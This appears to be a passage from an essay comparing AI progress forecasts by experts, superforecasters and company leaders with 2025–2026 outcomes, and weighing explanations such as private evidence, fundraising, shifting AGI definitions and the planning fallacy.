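In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. By his account, company leaders were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. He wrote that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

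He compared numerical forecasts, mostly from the institute's panel, with the latest results. He joined the panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
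| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Probably September 2026 |

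Most other panelists were less optimistic than Todd about the two test scores, so their errors were larger. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was also lower than the one AI Digest's respondents had made months earlier, even though theirs was for a date a year before his. They had just seen o3, while he was forecasting in the second half of 2025, when the mood was gloomier. The largest error is in the last row. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, AI needed 21 months for something that researchers expected to take more than 29 years, a stretch factor of about 0.06.

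Todd's rule for company leaders corresponds to a stretch factor between 1 and 3. OpenAI's forecast of a research intern (about 1) and Altman's prediction about agents (1 to 1.6, on a generous reading) fall inside that range. Amodei's forecast about code falls just outside it, at 3.1 or more, and only if he meant Anthropic's code. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" came true early, with a factor of about 0.5. It is too early to place Musk's forecast of April 2024, whose factor is at least 1.5 and still growing. Todd's rule is a fair summary of short-term claims, but it can't yet be tested well on forecasts of AGI, because almost none of them have come due.

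The comparison between groups is less solid than the rule. Panelists answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas the leaders chose their own subjects and often left the terms undefined, which makes their forecasts easier to grade generously. A fair comparison would require Amodei and Altman to answer the panel's questions in the same month as everyone else.

Most of the misses also share one cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Forecasters who made the same judgment were therefore wrong about mathematics, programming and task length together, so six misses of this kind are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. If progress had returned to the old trend, the company leaders' forecasts would have looked much worse.

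Todd has a stake in finding that the executives were nearly right, because it vindicates him too. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of repeating AI companies' hype. A commenter on a forum copy of the article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, complained that he had opened with chief executives, who are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines. Todd does report his own failures, including giving a 7% chance by December 2027 to the kind of mathematical breakthrough that OpenAI announced in September 2026. He also admits that his $225 billion revenue forecast for 2026 may prove too high.

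The AI Digest survey gives some independent support. Epoch AI found that respondents underestimated the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual). But they overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem (three times the actual figure). On the tests related to AI research, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next twelve months' results no more accurately than people who expected it later.

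Experts' forecasts have sometimes been accurate rather than too slow. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's 32 predicted milestones with what had happened and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

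### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind *AI 2027*, compared events with its scenario and estimated in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In October Todd cited a later estimate from the group of 70–90%. Milestones would take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario at 65% of its pace, and 1.1 to 1.4 times as long at 70–90%. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, a milestone it puts in September 2027 would arrive around the end of 2028 at a steady 65%, or between December 2027 and September 2028 at 70–90%.

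So the best-known forecast by outsiders was also too early, by a factor within the range Todd gives for company leaders. *AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. 80,000 Hours reports that, at the time of publication, the authors expected AI to surpass the best programmers about a year and a half later than in the story. Readers who took the date in the title as the authors' prediction thought them more optimistic than they were.

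In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down.

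A report by METR changed their minds. METR had spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

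The report made some of a developer's private evidence public, a rare chance to test whether such evidence explains the leaders' optimism. If it does, outsiders who see it should move towards the leaders' views, and many did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. Earlier in the year, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she had also found one of her January forecasts too cautious, because progress had overtaken it by early March.

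The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration all along, and asked why people had needed METR to confirm it. He mentioned that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On this point at least, the companies' statements were closer to METR's finding than the outsiders' forecasts. But Mowshowitz worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

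Anthropic redacted some of METR's key findings, so other outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Naam also found contrary evidence at other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data on how employees at OpenAI and Google work with AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His data don't cover Anthropic, and METR's report doesn't cover OpenAI, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Anyone who revised an industry-wide forecast because of one company's speed-up may have revised it too much.

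### What outsiders don't explain

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system runs from early 2025 to the summer of 2026, so it is the most convenient series to compare with the leaders' dates. The table uses the midpoints of their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date given in early 2025 | Date given in summer 2026 | Change | Months ahead of Metaculus, then and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
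| Metaculus | July 2031 | October 2032 | 15 months later | |
| Amodei | January 2027 | December 2027 | 11 months later | 54, then 58 |
| Altman | January 2027 | October 2026 | 3 months earlier | 54, then 72 |
| Hassabis | December 2030 | June 2030 | 6 months earlier | 7, then 28 |

Amodei's forecast moved almost exactly as far as the outsiders' did. It was about four and a half years ahead of theirs at the start and just under five at the end, a change too small to be meaningful given that he speaks of "a year or two". The difference is a little larger as a share of the remaining wait, which fell by 18% for him and 4% for them. Musk's rolling dates also moved later, but Metaculus's date for weakly general AI slipped even faster for most of a year. Musk's long record of missing his dates distinguishes him from people with nothing to sell, although the slippage alone does not.

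Altman's and Hassabis's forecasts did become more optimistic relative to the outsiders', by 18 and 21 months. In each case, 15 of those months arose because Metaculus moved later while they didn't. Neither leader suddenly became more optimistic, but they seem to have given little weight to the disappointments of 2025 that made other forecasters more cautious. A lower standard for AGI may explain Altman's gap. Hassabis kept his definition, so his gap is the most likely case of growing optimism in this comparison, though his June forecast was only a rough range.

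Since then the outsiders have moved as well. Kokotajlo brought his date forward by about a year between August and November. Legg revised his forecast less than three weeks after METR's report, whereas Hassabis had moved to his October date before it appeared. Hassabis's timing is consistent with his having already seen similar evidence inside Google, but also with his reacting faster to good news than to bad. A new Metaculus median would help distinguish these explanations. If it returns to about mid-2031, forecasters there will have fully reversed the amount they have moved their forecast later since early 2025, and Hassabis's unexplained lead as of June will shrink from 21 months to about six.

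## What could explain the pattern

The developers' forecasts don't all move the same way. The table sets them beside the median forecast on Metaculus.

| Forecast | Movement of the date | Slope | Response to good news | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, powerful AI | Slightly later | 0.5 to 0.7 | No earlier date | Not due; his code forecast has a stretch factor of at least 3.1, counting only Anthropic's code |
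| Altman, AGI | Midpoint slightly earlier, deadline much earlier | −0.15 (midpoint), −1.3 (deadline) | Little change after o1 and o3 | Not due; OpenAI's shorter claims have factors of 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Hassabis, AGI | Near 2030 until June 2026, then earlier | −1.1, but from −3.9 to 1.7 depending on the statements included | 14 months earlier within four months of 2026 | Not due |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Fixed at 2028 | 0 | Raised the probability from 50% to 65% in November 2026 | Not due |
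| Musk, AI smarter than any person | Later | 0.8 to 1.1 | No earlier date since April 2024 | First forecast missed |
| Musk, self-driving cars | Later | 1.0 | No earlier date since 2015 | Eleven misses in a row |
| Zuckerberg, AI agents | Early, then more cautious | Too few dates | More optimistic in early 2026, less so by July | Claim about 2025 probably wrong |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Later, then partly back | About 0.8 | About a year earlier in the first half of 2026 | Not due |

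Most of the leaders' predicted dates were early from the start and have stayed early, so optimism has grown less than critics of the industry might expect. A cause that was present all along, such as a company's need for money, can explain this, but it can explain why Hassabis moved his date in 2026 only if it grew stronger that year.

### Evidence, public and private

Leaders who respond only to evidence should move their dates later after bad news as readily as they move them earlier after good news. If they have private evidence, they should change their dates before outsiders do, and outsiders should follow once they see that evidence.

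Amodei fits this explanation well, since his date slipped by about as much as Metaculus's. Several outsiders also moved their dates earlier after METR published what it had found inside Anthropic. Altman and Hassabis fit less well, because neither moved to a later date in 2025, when the Metaculus median slipped by more than two years. They may have seen encouraging results inside their companies, and AI did progress faster in 2026 than most outsiders had expected. But a leader who ignored bad news would also have kept the same date and looked just as wise. Musk's self-driving forecasts are the hardest to explain this way, because the evidence is unlikely to have suggested, year after year, that full self-driving was about ten months away.

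Bond investors are outsiders too, and they lose money when they are wrong. For *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. He cited a paper by MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. He said this would suggest that the releases had, on average, disappointed investors.

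We would expect that if developers had talked up their models before each launch. But by the same martingale rule that applies to forecasters, investors who had been disappointed several times should have learned to expect less. Yields can also fall when frightened people buy safe bonds, and Halperin himself mentioned that AI's dangers might have this effect.

### Money and recruits

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a simpler explanation. Businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he said in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*. If fundraising drives the forecasts, we should expect leaders to name earlier dates while they are raising money than after they have raised it.

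The next table lines up some large sums with the nearest dated statements. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the figures for January 2023 and April 2025.

| Date | Money | Nearest statements | Did the date move earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI | May 2023: AI better than experts "conceivable" within ten years | No earlier statement to compare |
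| September 2024 | OpenAI seeks $6 billion to $6.5 billion | Same month: superintelligence "possible" in "a few thousand days" | Unclear |
| April 2025 | OpenAI raises up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion | January 2025: AGI "probably" by January 2029 | Hardly, compared with early 2024 |
| May 2026 | Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion | Same month: Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030 | Slightly, compared with February 2025 |
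| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public | June 2026: powerful AI "likely" after a year or two more of scaling | No, slightly later than in 2025 |

None of these sums came with a clearly earlier date. OpenAI sought several times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but Altman's date for AGI was still about 2029. Money may still have influenced the forecasts. Private pitches to investors may contain earlier dates than essays or interviews do, and a company that always needs money may choose an early date once and keep it.

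A closer match in time between statements and fundraising wouldn't prove much either. If a company raises money every nine months and spends six of those months talking to investors, two-thirds of its leader's statements would fall in a fundraising period by chance, and any three statements would have about a 30% chance of all doing so. A better test would compare what the same person says in months with and without fundraising. The closest thing to that comparison is Legg's forecast, which has kept the same date.

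Predicting early dates may also attract staff. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on sociologists who study how promises about a technology bring in investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promises more likely to come true. A leader who wants the best engineers therefore has a reason to say that the most important years are close. Companies rarely publish when they are competing hardest for staff, so this motive is even harder to match to the timing of claims than fundraising is.

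Altman's and Amodei's forecasts suggest that salesmanship did not set the dates. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the views of the journalist Kevin Roose, who regards Altman as a man who can sell anything to anyone. Roose thinks Amodei believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must finish before more reckless people do. Yet in early 2025 Altman's forecast was no earlier than Amodei's. The midpoints of both fell in January 2027, and Amodei's company had committed to the narrower range.

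### What managers forecast before they sell shares

Nobody has tested whether AI developers' forecasts become bolder before they raise money, but accounting researchers have studied similar behaviour in other companies. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, Lang and Lundholm (2000) studied publicly traded companies that were about to sell more shares. Starting six months before the sale, these companies published much more about themselves, even after accounting for their performance. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling.

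The number of forward-looking statements didn't change. US securities law discourages them before a share sale, so the companies promoted themselves in other ways. Share prices at companies that had sharply increased their publicity rose before the sale was announced, fell heavily at the announcement, and kept falling afterwards. Prices fell only slightly at companies that had published at a steady rate. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the extra publicity may have been hype, and may have let companies raise money more cheaply.

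Mergers with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) show what managers do when they have more freedom to forecast. A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business, which becomes a listed company without an ordinary initial offering. SPACs raised $0.1 billion in 2010 and $75.3 billion in 2020, according to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers mergers from 2004 to 2021. In 80% of them, the private business published projections, which looked four years ahead on average. Among businesses whose revenue after the merger was known, only 35% met or beat their projections, and the share was lower for projections that looked further ahead.

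If the projections had been unbiased guesses at the middle outcome, about half should have been met. The projected revenue growth was also about three times what companies achieved after ordinary offerings, according to Financial Advisor's *The Multibillion Dollar Risk Driving Big Banks Away From SPACs*. Blankespoor told the magazine that there was "a strong temptation" to make forecasts look better than reality, because a SPAC's sponsors gain so much from closing a deal. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), a separate study of 142 mergers, found that over 90% of the businesses gave at least one forecast and that the market at first responded positively.

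The AI leaders' short-term record is not obviously different. Six of their claims can now be scored: Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents, OpenAI's two about a research intern and "very small discoveries", Musk's about AI smarter than any one person, and Zuckerberg's about a mid-level engineer. Both of OpenAI's claims came true, and so did Altman's on a generous reading, but six claims are far too few to estimate a success rate.

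The comparison with SPAC forecasts is limited because auditors check revenue, whereas AGI has no agreed definition. The most optimistic managers may also have been the ones who chose SPACs, so some of the error in their forecasts could be sincere. In January 2024, US regulators increased the legal risk of making forecasts in these mergers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). A change like that is a useful test of whether incentives drive the forecasts, because it raises the legal risk of exaggerating without changing the managers' temperament.

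### The cost of being wrong in public

A failed forecast can also damage the person who made it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in a 2026 interview that fame had not made it harder for him to admit mistakes, because "when I'm wrong, pretty much everybody sees it" (*From Jensen Huang*). If visible failure is damaging, we would expect leaders to avoid dates that are both close and precise. Anthropic chose "late 2026 or early 2027", which is strange if the company only wanted excitement, because "within a few years" would have created almost as much excitement without the risk of embarrassment.

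The penalty for overly optimistic claims has not always been large. Musk missed eleven dates for self-driving cars and kept making forecasts, and a judge dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit about them. In Lang and Lundholm's study, all shareholders bore the later losses, while the company kept the money it had raised at the higher price.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a promise can avoid the penalty altogether, and calls AGI a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so it never has to be judged a failure. He describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise, including what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. Vivid stories about abundance or extinction then make the unknown seem real enough to invest in, and the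 investment makes the stories more believable, which attracts more investment.

He also writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competitive pressure and the need to stay ahead, but he doesn't test this. His evidence on timing is a handful of statements that Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made between 2011 and 2025. Legg's timeline hadn't shifted, and the statements can't show that anyone else's did, because they concern different achievements and mostly come from different people.

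If Belsunces Gonçalves is right, the predicted date of AGI should move later about as fast as time passes, so plotting predicted dates against the dates of the forecasts should give a slope near 1. Musk's forecasts fit this pattern. But the time left in Amodei's forecasts is shrinking, and Altman said AGI would exist inside OpenAI by the end of 2026, which is hardly an undefined future. The account fits the definition of AGI better, since it has stayed vague as the predicted dates have come closer.

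### Governments as the audience

A short timeline can support a political case for subsidies and power stations, because a rival country might build the technology first. It can equally support a case for strict rules, because there is little time left to write them. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that urgency mainly helps companies win investment and light regulation, and cites the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project as an example of what it can justify. Kersting sees warnings about AI's dangers as another way to gain power. In his paraphrase, the companies tell people that AI is so dangerous that only they can operate it, and people then depend on them.

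The same date can support opposite policies, so it doesn't show which policy the speaker wants, or whether he wants one at all. If forecasts have a political motive, officials should hear the earliest dates. Anthropic did nearly the reverse in March 2025, when its submission to the White House was more cautious than its web post. It did tell the White House to expect powerful AI within the president's term, a wording suited to that audience. A leader's dates should also change when his politics do. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and an earlier forecast would have helped his case, but his latest was slightly later than the one from 2025. Hassabis admitted to choosing provocative words to press governments, but he didn't say the same of his date.

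### The person or the position

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people at AI companies were optimistic before they joined, because those who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to join a company that spends heavily on them. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers with that opinion have little reason to work for a company built on scaling.

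This kind of selection predicts that leaders held their views before they had anything to sell, and that those views then changed little. Legg named 2028 before he founded DeepMind. Amodei recalls that in 2019, before Anthropic existed, he gave powerful AI about a 50% chance. Success also affects who becomes a leader. In Roose's telling, Altman and Amodei believed early in the gains from scaling while Hassabis doubted them, and Altman and Amodei took the lead. If scaling had failed, reporters would now be interviewing different people, who would probably predict later dates.

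The table tracks each speaker separately, which removes the effect of new optimists joining the conversation but not the effect of journalists who print a leader's "2027" and leave out his "might take much longer".

Barkett thinks the position matters as well as the person. He compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other in 2024, and found the same four moves in both. Each man distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then imagines human lifespans doubling. Both men present AI as the next stage of history, as if no company or investor had decided to build it, and Altman reduces decades of disputed research to "deep learning worked". Both mention risks but don't temper their forecasts. Both also describe a future that needs companies like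 theirs, while saying almost nothing about those companies as businesses.

The two men have different temperaments and compete for the same customers, so Barkett would have expected them to tell different stories. He concludes that something about running such a company pushes its leader towards the story both men tell. An unregulated company with a lot of money at stake needs to look like the natural guardian of the technology, and this story makes it look like one.

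He concedes that coordination, imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and argues only that they are unlikely to explain all of it. In a young industry, rivals can even benefit commercially from telling the same story, since it raises interest in all of them. His reading of the two essays is fair, but they aren't enough to separate the causes. He acknowledges that no other company is in quite the same position, so there is no comparable company that tells a different story.

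His argument also concerns how leaders talk about the future, and doesn't cover whether their predicted dates will change. One could test it when a company changes its leader. If he is right, the successor should soon talk like the predecessor, and the predecessor should become more restrained. In at least one case the second result did not occur, because Hassabis did not become more restrained after he handed over Google DeepMind.

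### Planning and self-persuasion

People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even without a financial incentive to do so. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. In the best-known study, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56, about 1.6 times as long. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. People are usually less optimistic when they predict how long someone else will take.

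If salesmanship explains the pattern, developers' private plans should be more cautious than their public promises, whereas if the planning fallacy explains it, the plans should set dates just as early. Meta is the best evidence for the planning fallacy. Its executives reorganised the whole company around agents that then improved more slowly than they expected, which nobody would do to impress an audience. But the fallacy concerns people's own projects, so it can explain Musk's dates for Teslas much better than his dates for AI in general. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI was too cautious about discoveries.

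Leaders may also come to believe what they say to others, as some students did in a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith. The students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and some were then paid to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average. Those paid $20 rated them −0.05, close to the −0.45 from students who hadn't had to mislead anyone. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students paid only $1 felt less uncomfortable if they decided that what they had said was true.

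This theory, applied literally, predicts very little self-persuasion in a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares. But few executives think they make forecasts for the money. Debating competitions are a closer comparison, because speakers have to persuade people repeatedly and organisers assign the sides at random. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported in 2022 that debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards whichever side they had been given, and that hearing the other side's arguments didn't close the gap between the two groups.

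If speaking optimistically in public makes people more optimistic, those who do it most should be more optimistic than colleagues who know the same things and say less. This fits Greenblatt's impression of Anthropic, where he knew of nobody else who predicted dates as early as Amodei's and Clark's. But the most optimistic founders may also be the most willing to give interviews. Without something like the debaters' random assignment, one can't tell whether the optimism or the public speaking came first.

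### Jensen Huang's AGI

A leader can also sound more optimistic because the meaning of a term such as AGI has changed. In 2023, Huang, whose company sells most developers their chips, defined AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. He expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI* (2026).

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different standard to Jensen Huang, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked whether this was five, ten or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he then weakened the standard, pointing out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but "you didn't say forever". An AI might create a simple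 app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before the business collapsed. Fridman had introduced his definition as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, but Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

On September 6, days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared on X that Astra had achieved AGI. He didn't mention the billion-dollar company, Roytburg notes. (She writes that Huang had chosen that definition himself, but the transcript shows that it was Fridman's.)

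Huang was answering different questions about AGI in late 2023 and March 2026, so the change in his dates doesn't necessarily show that he became more optimistic. In late 2023 the latest date he gave for AGI was late 2028, and by March 2026 the date was "now". Comparing only the dates gives a slope of about −1.1, as steep as Hassabis's. But in March 2026 Huang could consistently have believed that no AI would pass his 2023 tests for another two years.

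As Marcus pointed out, he had an obvious interest in the answer, since developers who believe that AGI has arrived may buy more chips. But Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the March interview and 2% on the first trading day after the September post, while shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. One day's trading is weak evidence of his motives, and an analyst told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to buy other AI shares.

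Days before Fridman released the interview, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind published a much stricter standard. They listed ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition, and proposed that AGI should at least match the median adult in all of them (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). So in one month, people used "AGI" for both a short-lived app business and a full set of human abilities.

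If shifting definitions explained most of the movement in the main table, speakers who kept their definitions should also have kept their dates. Amodei kept his definition and roughly kept his date. Hassabis kept his definition too, but in 2026 he moved his date 14 months earlier, so he must have had another reason. Shifting definitions fit OpenAI better. A speaker who declares AGI only because its definition has loosened should not change his other forecasts, and after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI still expected to need until March 2028 to build an automated AI researcher.
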